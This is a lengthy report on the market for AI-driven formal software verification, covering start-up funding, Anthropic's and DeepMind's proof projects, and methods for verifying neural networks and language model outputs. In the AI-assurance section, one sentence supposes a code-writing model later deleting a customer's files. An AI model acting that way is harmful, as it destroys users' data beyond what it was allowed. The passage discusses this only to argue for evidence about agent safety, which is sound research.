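Investors expect demand for proof to grow because AI has made code cheap to write. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, or less than 20 cents a line. Nobody was verifying it. The seL4 kernel and its proof cost $362 a line. At that price, proving such a compiler would cost about 1,800 times as much as writing it, so companies will buy proofs of ordinary software only if AI makes proofs far cheaper too.

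Carina Hong left a Stanford doctorate to found Axiom in March 2025. The company raised $64 million that October and $200 million in March 2026, at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Menlo Ventures, which led the second round, argued that language models will always produce code that is plausible rather than provably correct, and that this is not good enough for critical infrastructure.

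Axiom then had about 20 employees, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), so investors valued it at about $80 million per employee. Its best-known result was a perfect score in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates. It also reported high scores on a code-verification benchmark. It plans to sell proof to businesses that use AI-written code, but neither report names a customer. Its big announcement in November 2026 was again about mathematics. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* reports that Axiom's agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,650 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean.

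Harmonic, co-founded by Vlad Tenev of the share-trading company Robinhood, also started with mathematics. It raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. In October 2026 it extended its system, Aristotle, to C programs and Verilog chip designs, according to the news channel CNA. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, says Aristotle took four hours to reconstruct some of the laboratory's reactor-control software from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. The laboratory used the product but may not have paid for it.

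Inc. Russia reports that chip makers including Nvidia are testing Harmonic's Aristotle, and that Harmonic has raised $295 million in total. Nvidia's venture arm has invested in Harmonic, so Nvidia's interest is weaker evidence of demand than interest from a company with no stake. But Nvidia was also both an investor in and a customer of Jasper, a chip-verification company that succeeded. Jasper sold for about an eighth of Harmonic's valuation, so Harmonic's investors must expect a much larger market than chip verification offered when Jasper was sold.

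&Truth came out of secrecy on 29 October 2026 with $70 million from investors it did not name. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, describes it as a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Clark Barrett, who helped develop the solver cvc5 at Stanford, is its co-chief executive. The company intends to check code in any programming language and produce proofs that others can inspect, but it has not said who will buy them.

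The company says AI can speed up verification at least a hundredfold and that its own automation adds another factor of a hundred. Together these would cut the 22.7 person-years spent on seL4 to about four hours. It published no benchmarks to support the claim. Other evidence gives very different figures:

- A researcher who later joined &Truth had built an AI tool with colleagues that verified Signal's messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months, according to Inc. Russia. That is about 550 times less working time.
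- Ilya Sergey, now &Truth's chief science officer, used Anthropic's Claude to help verify part of the programming language Move in Lean. He finished in 27 working days and estimated that it would have taken five to six months without AI, which is about a fourfold improvement. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies still needed a person.

The difference is partly due to timing, since AI systems improved quickly during 2026, and partly due to difficulty. A fast result in a favourable case is weak evidence of what a customer with an undocumented program would have to pay.

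### Smaller companies with narrower products

There is clearer evidence that Theorem, a company of four people when it raised $6 million, has customers. VentureBeat reports that it works with AI laboratories, makers of chip-design software and companies that compute on graphics processors. One unnamed customer had a slow, unreliable program and a 1,500-page specification for it. Theorem condensed the specification into a few hundred lines that a computer could run, and its system generated 16,000 lines of new code that ran a hundred times faster than the old program. An automatic check compared the new code's behaviour with the short specification, and the customer deployed the code without reading it. Theorem and Anthropic have since verified properties of open-source libraries.

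Logical Intelligence launched with 16 staff. Its agent Aleph turns code into proofs, and another agent, Noa, looks for bugs in existing programs. Upstarts Media's *Math-Whiz Startups Push A New Way To Check If AI Code Really Works* lists digital currency, health records, aircraft and chips among the uses the company has in mind.

Pramaana Labs checks AI answers instead of code. It raised $27 million and is starting with tax, medicine, cybersecurity and financial compliance, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). Experts help it translate a body of rules, such as the American tax code, into a formal language. The system restates a user's question as a formal claim, then either proves the claim or points to the rule that the answer breaks. Pramaana's backers include Sriram Rajamani, who co-founded the SLAM project.

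Pramaana says its system has yet to give a confident but wrong verified answer. The weak point is the translation from ordinary language into Lean. Suppose a tax rule requires a child to live with a parent for more than half the year, and a parent writes that the child "mostly" lives with them. If the system takes "mostly" to mean 200 nights when the true number is 170, Lean will correctly prove from that figure that the parent qualifies for relief, but the parent will still owe the tax. The report of Pramaana's funding names no customers.

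### Smart contracts

The best-documented paying customer of these start-ups is in digital currency. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. Anyone can call it, including thieves, and usually nobody can reverse a payment.

In a hypothetical example, a contract holds 1,000 coins, of which 100 belong to Ann. Its withdrawal routine has three steps: look up Ann's balance, send her that many coins, and set her balance to zero. Sending coins can start a program belonging to the recipient. Ann's program immediately calls the withdrawal routine again. The contract has not reached its third step, so it still records a balance of 100 and pays her again. She can repeat this until the contract is empty. A test in which an honest customer withdraws once would not reveal this flaw.

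Proving the contract safe would require an invariant, such as "the coins held equal the sum of the recorded balances". When Ann's program takes over, the contract holds 900 coins but its records still add up to 1,000, so the proof fails at that point. If the contract sets her balance to zero before it sends the coins, both figures are 900 and the proof succeeds.

Smart contracts became an early market for formal verification because the losses are immediate, public and easy to count, and because they fall on people who can pay for a proof or demand one. Depositors who lose coins can see the theft and move whatever remains to another exchange. An exchange has no business without deposits, so it has a strong reason to protect them. For a pool holding $60 million, a $300,000 proof is worth buying if it lowers the chance of losing everything by half a percentage point. The contracts are also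 short, and their most important rule is often easy to state.

The London company Sequent grew out of such a loss. In 2021 Charles Cooper accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a language for writing smart contracts. Two years later, attackers used it to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects (Dina, 2026, *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*). A proof about the contracts' source code would not have exposed a compiler error, the kind of error Leroy built CompCert to rule out. Ramana Kumar, who had helped create CakeML, another verified compiler, offered to help, and he and Cooper founded Sequent.

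Sequent's customers state safety rules in plain language, an AI system searches for a proof, and the proof assistant HOL4, rather than Lean, checks it. For one type of pool, Sequent has proved that no user can take more than a set amount from depositors, whatever sequence of actions the user takes. Its first paying customer is Curve. Sequent has raised only $2.2 million, though it is the start-up with a named paying customer.

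Blockchain companies have bought other kinds of assurance. Ethereum used Antithesis, a company that tests software in simulation, before a major change to its network in 2022. The tests found several serious bugs, according to Antithesis (2024).

### What companies return to Lean

&Truth has made the most explicit promise. It plans to release its "foundational libraries" as open-source software, and is building on Lean and CSLib, a free library of formalised computer science. The company can decide which libraries count as foundational, and it could apparently keep its promise without releasing its proof automation, the source of its claimed hundredfold advantage. Barrett sits on CSLib's steering committee with de Moura and others from Amazon and Google DeepMind, so he will at least know what other users need.

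Large companies have already contributed code and ideas in return. Google DeepMind proved that the compiled encryption code in Signal matches its specification. It published the proof, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Others who want to verify programs for the same type of processor can now learn from the proof's Lean model of the processor's instructions.

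A meeting at Google in December 2025 led to an improvement in Lean that can benefit every company using it to verify software. Verification tools break a program into small claims, sometimes thousands of them, and prove each one. In Lean, the time this took grew faster than the program's length, which made verifying large programs impractical. Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the problem to a tiny language and a test program that repeatedly adds and subtracts the same number. The Lean FRO then developed a new framework, SymM, whose running time on this test grew only in proportion to the program's length, up to 1,000 repetitions. An intern rebuilt a verifier called Velvet on SymM. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, the language AWS used for Cedar, but the rebuilt version was faster on 24 of 27 preliminary tests.

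Reports of the start-ups' funding rounds mention no payments to the Lean FRO or Mathlib, though some could exist. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a Simons Foundation programme in October 2026. The programme pays for workshops and other help for mathematicians coping with AI-written results, but does not appear to cover the upkeep of Lean.

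If Axiom, Harmonic, &Truth and Pramaana each gave 1% of what they have raised, together they could pay the Lean FRO's 20 engineers for about a year. All four would suffer if work on Lean slowed, but they are in the same position as the twenty firms with the $30 million tool, except that donors have already paid for Lean.

The donors do not intend to fund Lean permanently. Sloan's grant called for a permanent Lean Foundation to follow the Lean FRO, a temporary organisation whose five years end in 2028. The FRO has said it wants a foundation like those behind the Linux operating system and the Rust language, where member companies pay much of the cost. That would show how much Lean's commercial users are willing to spend on it.

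### What the sceptics say

Most software has no specification to prove it against. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told the New York Times that it isn't always possible to say what correct code would be, especially for something like a social media service with millions of unpredictable users. The companies doing best so far have chosen software with clear rules. In one such case, described in the Lean FRO's talk, a general-purpose AI system rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem is useful, but it doesn't require the program to make any file smaller.

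Start-ups reply that AI can help to write specifications as well as proofs. Theorem did this for its customer's 1,500 pages, and Sequent translates rules from plain language. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who led much of the seL4 verification and founded Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI may give developers a false sense of security. Their warning matters because a mistaken specification produces no error message. Theorem's example suggests that people can reasonably review a few hundred lines, but the reviewer must know the business, and that person's time will not become cheaper as fast as the proofs do.

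Will Wilson, who runs Antithesis, objects that proofs don't protect against failing hardware or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests still found defects in the verified code. Wilson sells a rival product, but his experience resembles Intel's with the Core i7, where the remaining bugs came from faulty specifications and unfinished proofs. Sergey compares verification to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge. The comparison supports both men, since a large bridge needs both calculations before it is built and an inspection of the steel before it opens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also says that proof will not solve every problem, but he considers it an important defence against attacks.

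Cost is the oldest objection to formal verification, and the one the companies answer best. Jason Gross of Theorem spent his doctorate on verified cryptography that now protects web traffic, which he estimates took 15 person-years. He says AI now writes all such proofs, and that it may soon be gross negligence to leave critical systems without them. Time is also an obstacle. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but according to Inc. Russia its specialists have to be cautious about updates because each audit takes so long. Faster proof repair could help Apple more than a cheaper first proof.

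Cheaper proofs could also hurt the start-ups. An investor told Upstarts Media that most AI-generated code would probably never be verified, and other sceptics doubt that customers will need specialised systems as general ones improve. The zlib proof came from a general-purpose AI system, and DeepMind used its own Gemini agents for Signal. Axiom's investors may gain little if anyone with a subscription to such a system can produce proofs in Lean, though customers will benefit greatly.

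Customers who want reliable software can already buy thorough testing, which does not require them to write a full specification. Antithesis, which sells such testing, has named MongoDB and Palantir as customers besides Ethereum. In late 2025 it raised $105 million in a round led by the trading firm Jane Street, which was already a customer, according to Antithesis (2026). An investment by an existing customer is stronger evidence of demand than a venture fund's forecast.

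## AI laboratories prove properties of existing software

Testing makes software safer only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds, and in 2026 AI systems began to find security flaws faster than programmers could fix them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind then tried using AI to prove that software already in use was free of certain kinds of flaw.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that protect critical software access to Claude Mythos, its best models for finding security flaws. These partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. More than 33,000 of these flaws have been rated high or critical in severity so far. The partners' total comes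 from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic, which sells the models, thinks the true figure is at least five times higher.

By 22 May Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 91%, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. The rate may be lower for the rest, because Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious. The programmers who maintain the projects had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Reported flaws with no known fix had therefore risen from about 1,500 to about 4,500 in five months.

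Maintainers had had little time to deal with the newest reports, and some may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. But Anthropic itself describes checking, disclosure and patching as the new bottleneck, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026). The Geek's *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* reports that Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who had agreed to receive them. This speeds up disclosure but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

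Each repair removes one flaw. A proof can show that no input will ever cause a flaw of a given kind.

### How a fuzz test becomes a specification

Programmers already look for crashes with fuzz tests, small programs that pass a string of bytes to part of a library, such as an image decoder. A fuzzing tool runs the test repeatedly with different bytes and watches for crashes, but no tool can try every input. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries.

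Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Frontier Red Team and the start-up Theorem used Claude in October 2026 to turn fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test already defines where the bytes enter the library, and it may contain assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. To make a specification, Claude replaced the particular bytes of each run with a statement about all possible bytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the resulting theorem is roughly that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. If a fuzz test compresses some data, decompresses it and asserts that nothing has changed, the theorem covers that assertion too.

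In an invented example, a decoder counts the input bytes it has left to read. Each pass through its loop reads four bytes and subtracts 4 from the count, and the loop stops when the count is 0. For a 12-byte input, the count goes 12, 8, 4, 0. For a 10-byte input, it goes 10, 6, 2 and then wraps round to 4,294,967,294 because it cannot be negative, so the decoder keeps reading far beyond the end of its input.

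To prove the decoder safe, Claude would need an invariant, such as "the count equals the number of bytes left". Subtracting 4 preserves this only if at least four bytes remain, but the loop's test guarantees only that the count is not 0, so the proof fails at the subtraction. If a programmer makes the loop continue only while the count is at least 4, the proof succeeds. A fuzzing tool would find this bug almost at once, but other bugs appear only with much rarer inputs.

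Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). That is about 750,000 lines per test, more than the whole seL4 project had produced by 2014. Line count is a poor measure of how much Claude proved, since machine-written proofs can be longer than they need to be.

The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so users don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. They don't have to trust the compiler either, because the theorems are about the compiled programs. They do have to trust Rocq's core, the description of what each processor instruction does, the model of the operating system and the wording of each theorem.

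### What Claude found and what the proofs leave out

Claude found hundreds of bugs, some of which tests had missed for years, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In one, similar to the bug in the invented decoder, a counter fell below zero during decompression, and the program could then write outside its permitted memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Another depended on the order of a program's file operations. Claude also found a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

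Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. A maintainer who receives a fix with a proof has less to check than one who receives only a bug report, but still has to decide whether the corrected program does what its users want.

The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor found in few phones or servers. Companies that run the same libraries on Intel or Arm chips use different compiled files. They benefit from the bug fixes, but they can rely on the proofs only if they trust their own compiler and the code behaves the same way on their chips as on RISC-V. The programs also ran a single thread in a modelled version of Linux, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when several threads run at once. They also do not cover parts of a library that no fuzz test reaches.

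A proof that a decoder never crashes does not show that its output is correct, since a decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would never crash either. Microsoft's driver checker had the same limitation. It could cover thousands of drivers because it did not check whether each one did its particular job. Hardly anyone wants a library to crash, so Claude could try to prove the same property of 123 libraries without being told what each was for.

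### How DeepMind verified Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had proved a harder kind of property. They had verified the main protections of the Signal protocol down to individual machine instructions (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. DeepMind calls the system that organises the agents AlphaProof Code.

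Signal limits the damage from a stolen key by changing keys constantly. In simplified form, a phone derives each message's key from a secret value, then replaces that value by putting it through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A thief who copies the fifth value can't work back to the fourth, so earlier messages remain private. The thief could work forwards to the sixth, so the two phones also regularly mix in fresh secrets. Later messages then become private again, as long as the thief no longer has access to the phone.

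DeepMind's researchers wanted to prove that Signal's compiled code provides this kind of protection. Tom's Hardware and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for different kinds of agent, including specification writers and proof workers.
2. Agents described in Lean what an Arm processor's instructions do and how a Linux program uses memory and calls on the operating system.
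3. People and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol itself and 5.3 million connecting it to the compiled instructions.
5. Agents audited the result and picked out 1% of the code base for people to examine.

The work took four weeks. Human judgement shaped the specifications, while the proofs were mostly automatic because Lean could reject any bad step.

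Lean can't check whether the specifications express what Signal's users need, or whether the description of the processor is accurate. These parts come to about 26,000 lines, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. If the processor description is wrong, the theorem might not hold for the real processor. One of the bugs that random testing exposed in CompCert came from a mistaken model of the hardware.

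One reader of Schneier's blog post about the project, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), asked who would read six million lines. The reader estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines, which would make the proof 650 paperbacks long. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised much the same objection in 1979, and the answer is still that a small checker can verify the proof, so people don't have to read it. The 26,000 lines that people do have to trust would fill fewer than three paperbacks, but they would be very slow to read.

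### Testing the specification with old bugs

DeepMind also tested whether its specification was strong enough to exclude real mistakes. The researchers took a separate copy of the code and restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. These proofs are better evidence than a failure to prove the altered version secure, because an agent can fail to find a proof even when one exists.

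The test rules out some empty specifications, such as one that any program would satisfy. But it covers only two bugs, both of which the researchers knew about. The specification could still allow a kind of flaw that nobody has thought of.

AlphaProof Code found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it checked, but it did not check the whole app. The theorem about the encryption library would remain true even if someone added code to copy messages after decryption or took lasting control of the phone. The proof also assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic routines work correctly. Some of these have their own proofs. Cryspen has verified its version of ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers, and helped Signal to use it, according to the company's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*.

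Kohli and Chaudhuri said that nobody had previously verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol "like this" by any method. How new the result is depends on what "like this" means, because Cryspen had already proved some properties of Signal's source code and Project Everest had verified parts of the software that protects web traffic. DeepMind's proof goes further than Cryspen's by linking Signal's security goals to the compiled program.

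### How much cheaper has proof become?

Reports of the Signal project often compare it with seL4. Tom's Hardware writes that seL4 took twenty years to prove, which would be 260 times as long as the Signal project's four weeks. But the usual figure, given in *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), is about twenty person-years. If ten people at DeepMind worked full-time for the four weeks, they spent about three quarters of a person-year, and seL4 took about 26 times as much work.

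Even the second comparison is rough, and the team of ten is hypothetical. The seL4 team proved that a whole kernel meets its specification, while DeepMind proved chosen security properties and assumed that the basic cryptography works. The seL4 effort also included years of work on tools, whereas DeepMind began with a mature proof assistant and earlier studies of Signal.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of computing. DeepMind has not disclosed what its project cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to make verifying critical components much cheaper, which suggests the price of running the models still matters. A dollar figure for either experiment would be more useful than a count of weeks or lines.

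AI still saves a lot of labour. The seL4 specialists verified only a few lines of code a day, and no team working at that rate could have covered 123 libraries in a reasonable time. AI also makes it easier to keep proofs up to date. Changes to seL4 sometimes required months of work on its proof, while Claude could repair a program and write a new proof without a specialist working through it. If that holds for larger changes, it will remove one of the main reasons companies have avoided full proof.

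In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this change. He argued that cheaper proof would make far more software worth verifying, and that AI-written code would increase the need for verification. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. His argument depends on somebody knowing what "correct" means for each program.

### Deciding what to prove

Most of the effort at DeepMind went into specifications, whereas writing the abstract specification was a tiny part of the work on seL4. The researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that working with real code tested the published literature on the protocol, presumably because a program must specify details that a paper can leave vague.

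Suppose a company pays $8 million for verification by hand, of which $1 million is for specifications and review. If AI makes everything else a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to $1.07 million. The firm that declined an $8 million proof at the start of this history would now buy one, because it expected the proof to save it $7.5 million. Another hundredfold reduction would save less than $70,000, so any larger savings would have to come from specifications and review.

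Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of this expense by using tests that programmers had already written, which was possible because those tests mainly check for crashes. DeepMind had to decide what an attacker might do and what should stay secret afterwards, which takes knowledge of both cryptography and logic.

Even specialists can leave important features out of a proof. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) published what they describe as the first formal analysis to cover all the features of the Double Ratchet, the part of Signal's protocol that changes the keys. They included messages that arrive out of order, and found three attacks on the protocol. DeepMind's report of no new flaws may still be right, because the two teams may have examined different properties or versions. But a proof that assumes messages always arrive in order would not reveal flaws in how the protocol handles out-of-order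 messages.

Some software has no complete definition to start from. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) applied Claude to CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python's manual describes normal use but leaves many unusual cases open, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. The agents therefore copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and ran tens of thousands of tests on each copy to check whether it matched the original. They then proved theorems about the copies. A second agent had to approve the work on each function.

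By November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of the program. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory. Proofs about a copy don't guarantee anything about the original, because tests may miss a difference between the two. But for each odd case the proofs expose, someone who knows Python has to decide whether the behaviour is a mistake or something that existing programs rely on. A proof checker can't make all of those decisions, so some are left to the maintainers who received the reports.

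Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about work at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads its Claude Code product, had the model Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit using only a couple of short prompts, and it proposed 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows that the rest of the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells that expertise, but DeepMind's researchers reached the same conclusion even though proofs were the selling point of their own project.

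AI can also help with specifications. It drafted some of Signal's, and it can suggest cases that people have forgotten. The cost of review will probably fall as a result, but people still have to choose between goals. For example, if a messaging app loses its connection halfway through a key change, it can refuse to send the next message, which favours secrecy, or send it under the old key, which favours delivery. A proof assistant cannot determine which the users would prefer.

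### Who paid for the experiments

No customer seems to have paid for either experiment. DeepMind verified Signal free of charge as research, and Google has not said whether it will sell a verification service, according to UA.News. Anthropic presented its proofs as research by its own team and Theorem.

Both laboratories had commercial reasons to do this work. The results help them market Claude and Gemini to companies that need secure software. Google also uses the Signal protocol in its own messaging app, so it benefits from better evidence that the code is safe. Google's competitor Meta gets the same benefit for WhatsApp without funding the work. Anthropic has another reason to help defenders, because its models have made flaws much easier to find.

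The laboratories also built on work that others had financed. Rocq came from the French public institute Inria, and the start-up Theorem brought venture capital and experience of verified cryptography. The fuzz tests came from OSS-Fuzz, so programmers had already done much of the specification work for another purpose. DeepMind relied on Lean, which Microsoft started and donors now help to maintain. DeepMind's agents wrote their own description of the Arm processor. According to the Lean FRO, a separate project, Kraken, had begun modelling Intel-type processors in Lean after the meeting at Google in December 2025.

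Researchers had been proving properties of Signal for years. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers from Inria, Cryspen and Signal verified the design of PQXDH, the method two phones use to agree their first secret. They found problems and worked together to improve the protocol. Cryspen later checked some of Signal's code with F*, the language used in Project Everest, which Microsoft and Inria had supported. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that Signal's earlier verification work had helped them go faster. The four weeks therefore do not include a good deal of earlier work by public institutes, a non-profit and other companies.

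The Beneficial AI Foundation, a philanthropy, is funding Signal Shot, a programme to prove in Lean that Signal's messaging software is correct, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. In slides about Signal Shot, de Moura says that verifying software as large as Signal would be slow and painful without SymM, the Lean FRO's new framework.

DeepMind is publishing its specification and proof, so Signal Shot and others can build on them. Publishing makes the work more useful but harder to charge for. Companies can also use the 123 libraries without paying their maintainers, so each company has a reason to let the others pay for a proof.

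## Who pays for the assurance of AI systems themselves

A proof that Claude writes and Rocq accepts can show that a program will not crash, but it is no evidence that Claude itself will behave safely. The same model might later delete a customer's files, and the proof would still be valid. Anyone who relies on AI agents therefore needs evidence about the agents as well as their code. The most demanding kind is deep assurance, which here means going beyond a record of passed tests to evidence of why a system will behave safely, including in conditions that nobody has tested.

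### Why a model is harder to verify than its code

A verifier needs a specification. People can usually write at least a partial one for a program, even if it only requires that the program never crash. AI systems now write some specifications, and *VerusEval* (2026) describes a way to judge them for Rust programs. The verifier compares each specification with a trusted reference to see whether it is weaker or stronger. The paper applies this method to 13,716 AI-generated results from 762 programming tasks.

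Nobody has such a reference for safe behavior by a general-purpose assistant. An explanation of how a lock works may help a locksmith or a burglar, so a rule about the text alone can't determine whether a model should provide it.

The structure of a model is another obstacle. The seL4 verifiers could work through the kernel one function at a time because programmers had written each function for a specific purpose. A neural network consists of thousands to billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts to improve the network's outputs. Nobody assigns a purpose to any of these parameters, so a verifier has no obvious place to put an invariant.

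### What network verifiers can prove

Researchers have concentrated on properties of networks that they can state exactly. The one they study most is local robustness, which means that if a network recognises a photograph of a cat, it also recognises every photograph that differs only slightly from it. Testing can't establish this because there are too many photographs to try. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1465 possible images.

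A verifier calculates limits on what the network can output. Take a tiny network whose input x lies between −1 and 1. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Neuron B does the same with −x, and the network adds the two outputs. The total never exceeds 1, because neither neuron can exceed 1 and only one can be above 0 at a time. A crude verifier calculates a limit of 1 for each neuron separately, so it can prove only that the total is at most 2. A better verifier expresses each limit in terms of x. A's output is never above (x + 1)/2, and B's is never above (1 − x)/2. When these limits are added, x cancels, which proves that the total is at most 1.

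In larger networks even these limits are often too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one in which a neuron is active and one in which it is not. Each further uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, as each bit of memory does in model checking. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Memory is also a constraint, since a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 GB before the verifier has calculated anything. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by 34 to 39% on some networks, without changing the results, by spreading the parameters over two graphics processors.

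*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the specified property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000. Their designers had kept them small so that verification tools could handle them, and they classified only about 60% of images correctly. Llama 3.3, an open language model, has 70 billion parameters, some 920,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer.

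Robustness is hard to achieve and to prove, even for small images. One of the best networks trained to be robust classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could certify only 66% as staying correct under any small change, and it ran out of time on 6.6%.

Network verification works best when engineers can state what they want in physical terms. One of the competition's standard problems is an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Engineers can describe when it should advise a turn using only distances, angles and speeds. The closest the competition comes to language is a pair of small text classifiers, meant as filters for larger systems. The proofs cover these classifiers but not the larger network that turns each sentence into numbers for them.

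AI is making verifiers cheaper to build. Two people at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, and the organisers found no wrong answers from it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and the next year's report ranked thirteen. Both reports still describe network verification as an open problem.

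### Bounds on what a language model will write

Language models add a difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to calculate how often a response will be acceptable.

In an invented example, someone asks a model for a stranger's email address. BEAVER explores the most likely responses first, and a separate program checks each finished one for private data. So far, the responses that passed account for 85% of the probability and those that failed for 6%. BEAVER has not finished exploring the other 9%. Those responses could all pass or all fail, so the chance of an acceptable response is between 85% and 94%. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if this chance is at least 90%,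 so BEAVER must search further to decide whether this one is safe.

They tested five open models with up to 70 billion parameters, far more than ordinary network verifiers can handle, and needed about two minutes per prompt. Of 300 prompts meant to draw out toxic language, they certified 279 as risky for Llama 3.3 and one as safe. These results are useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, but they cover only responses of up to 32 tokens, and an agent that works for an afternoon may write many thousands. Even a prompt certified as safe may produce an unacceptable response one time in ten.

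The guarantee also depends on the checking program, which for toxicity is another AI classifier that makes mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. *Lumos* (2025) partly addresses this with a programming language for describing the situations a model may face and the behaviour people want from it, and then estimates how often the model complies. This makes specifications easier to write and change, but somebody still has to decide what to include in them.

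Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for checking its answers. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and Wadhwa and colleagues examined cases in which such a model had drafted secure code while reasoning. BEAVER certified the resulting answer as risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and his colleagues, proposes an approach that does not have to start inside the network. It has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's surroundings respond to its actions, a safety specification describes which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm is impossible.

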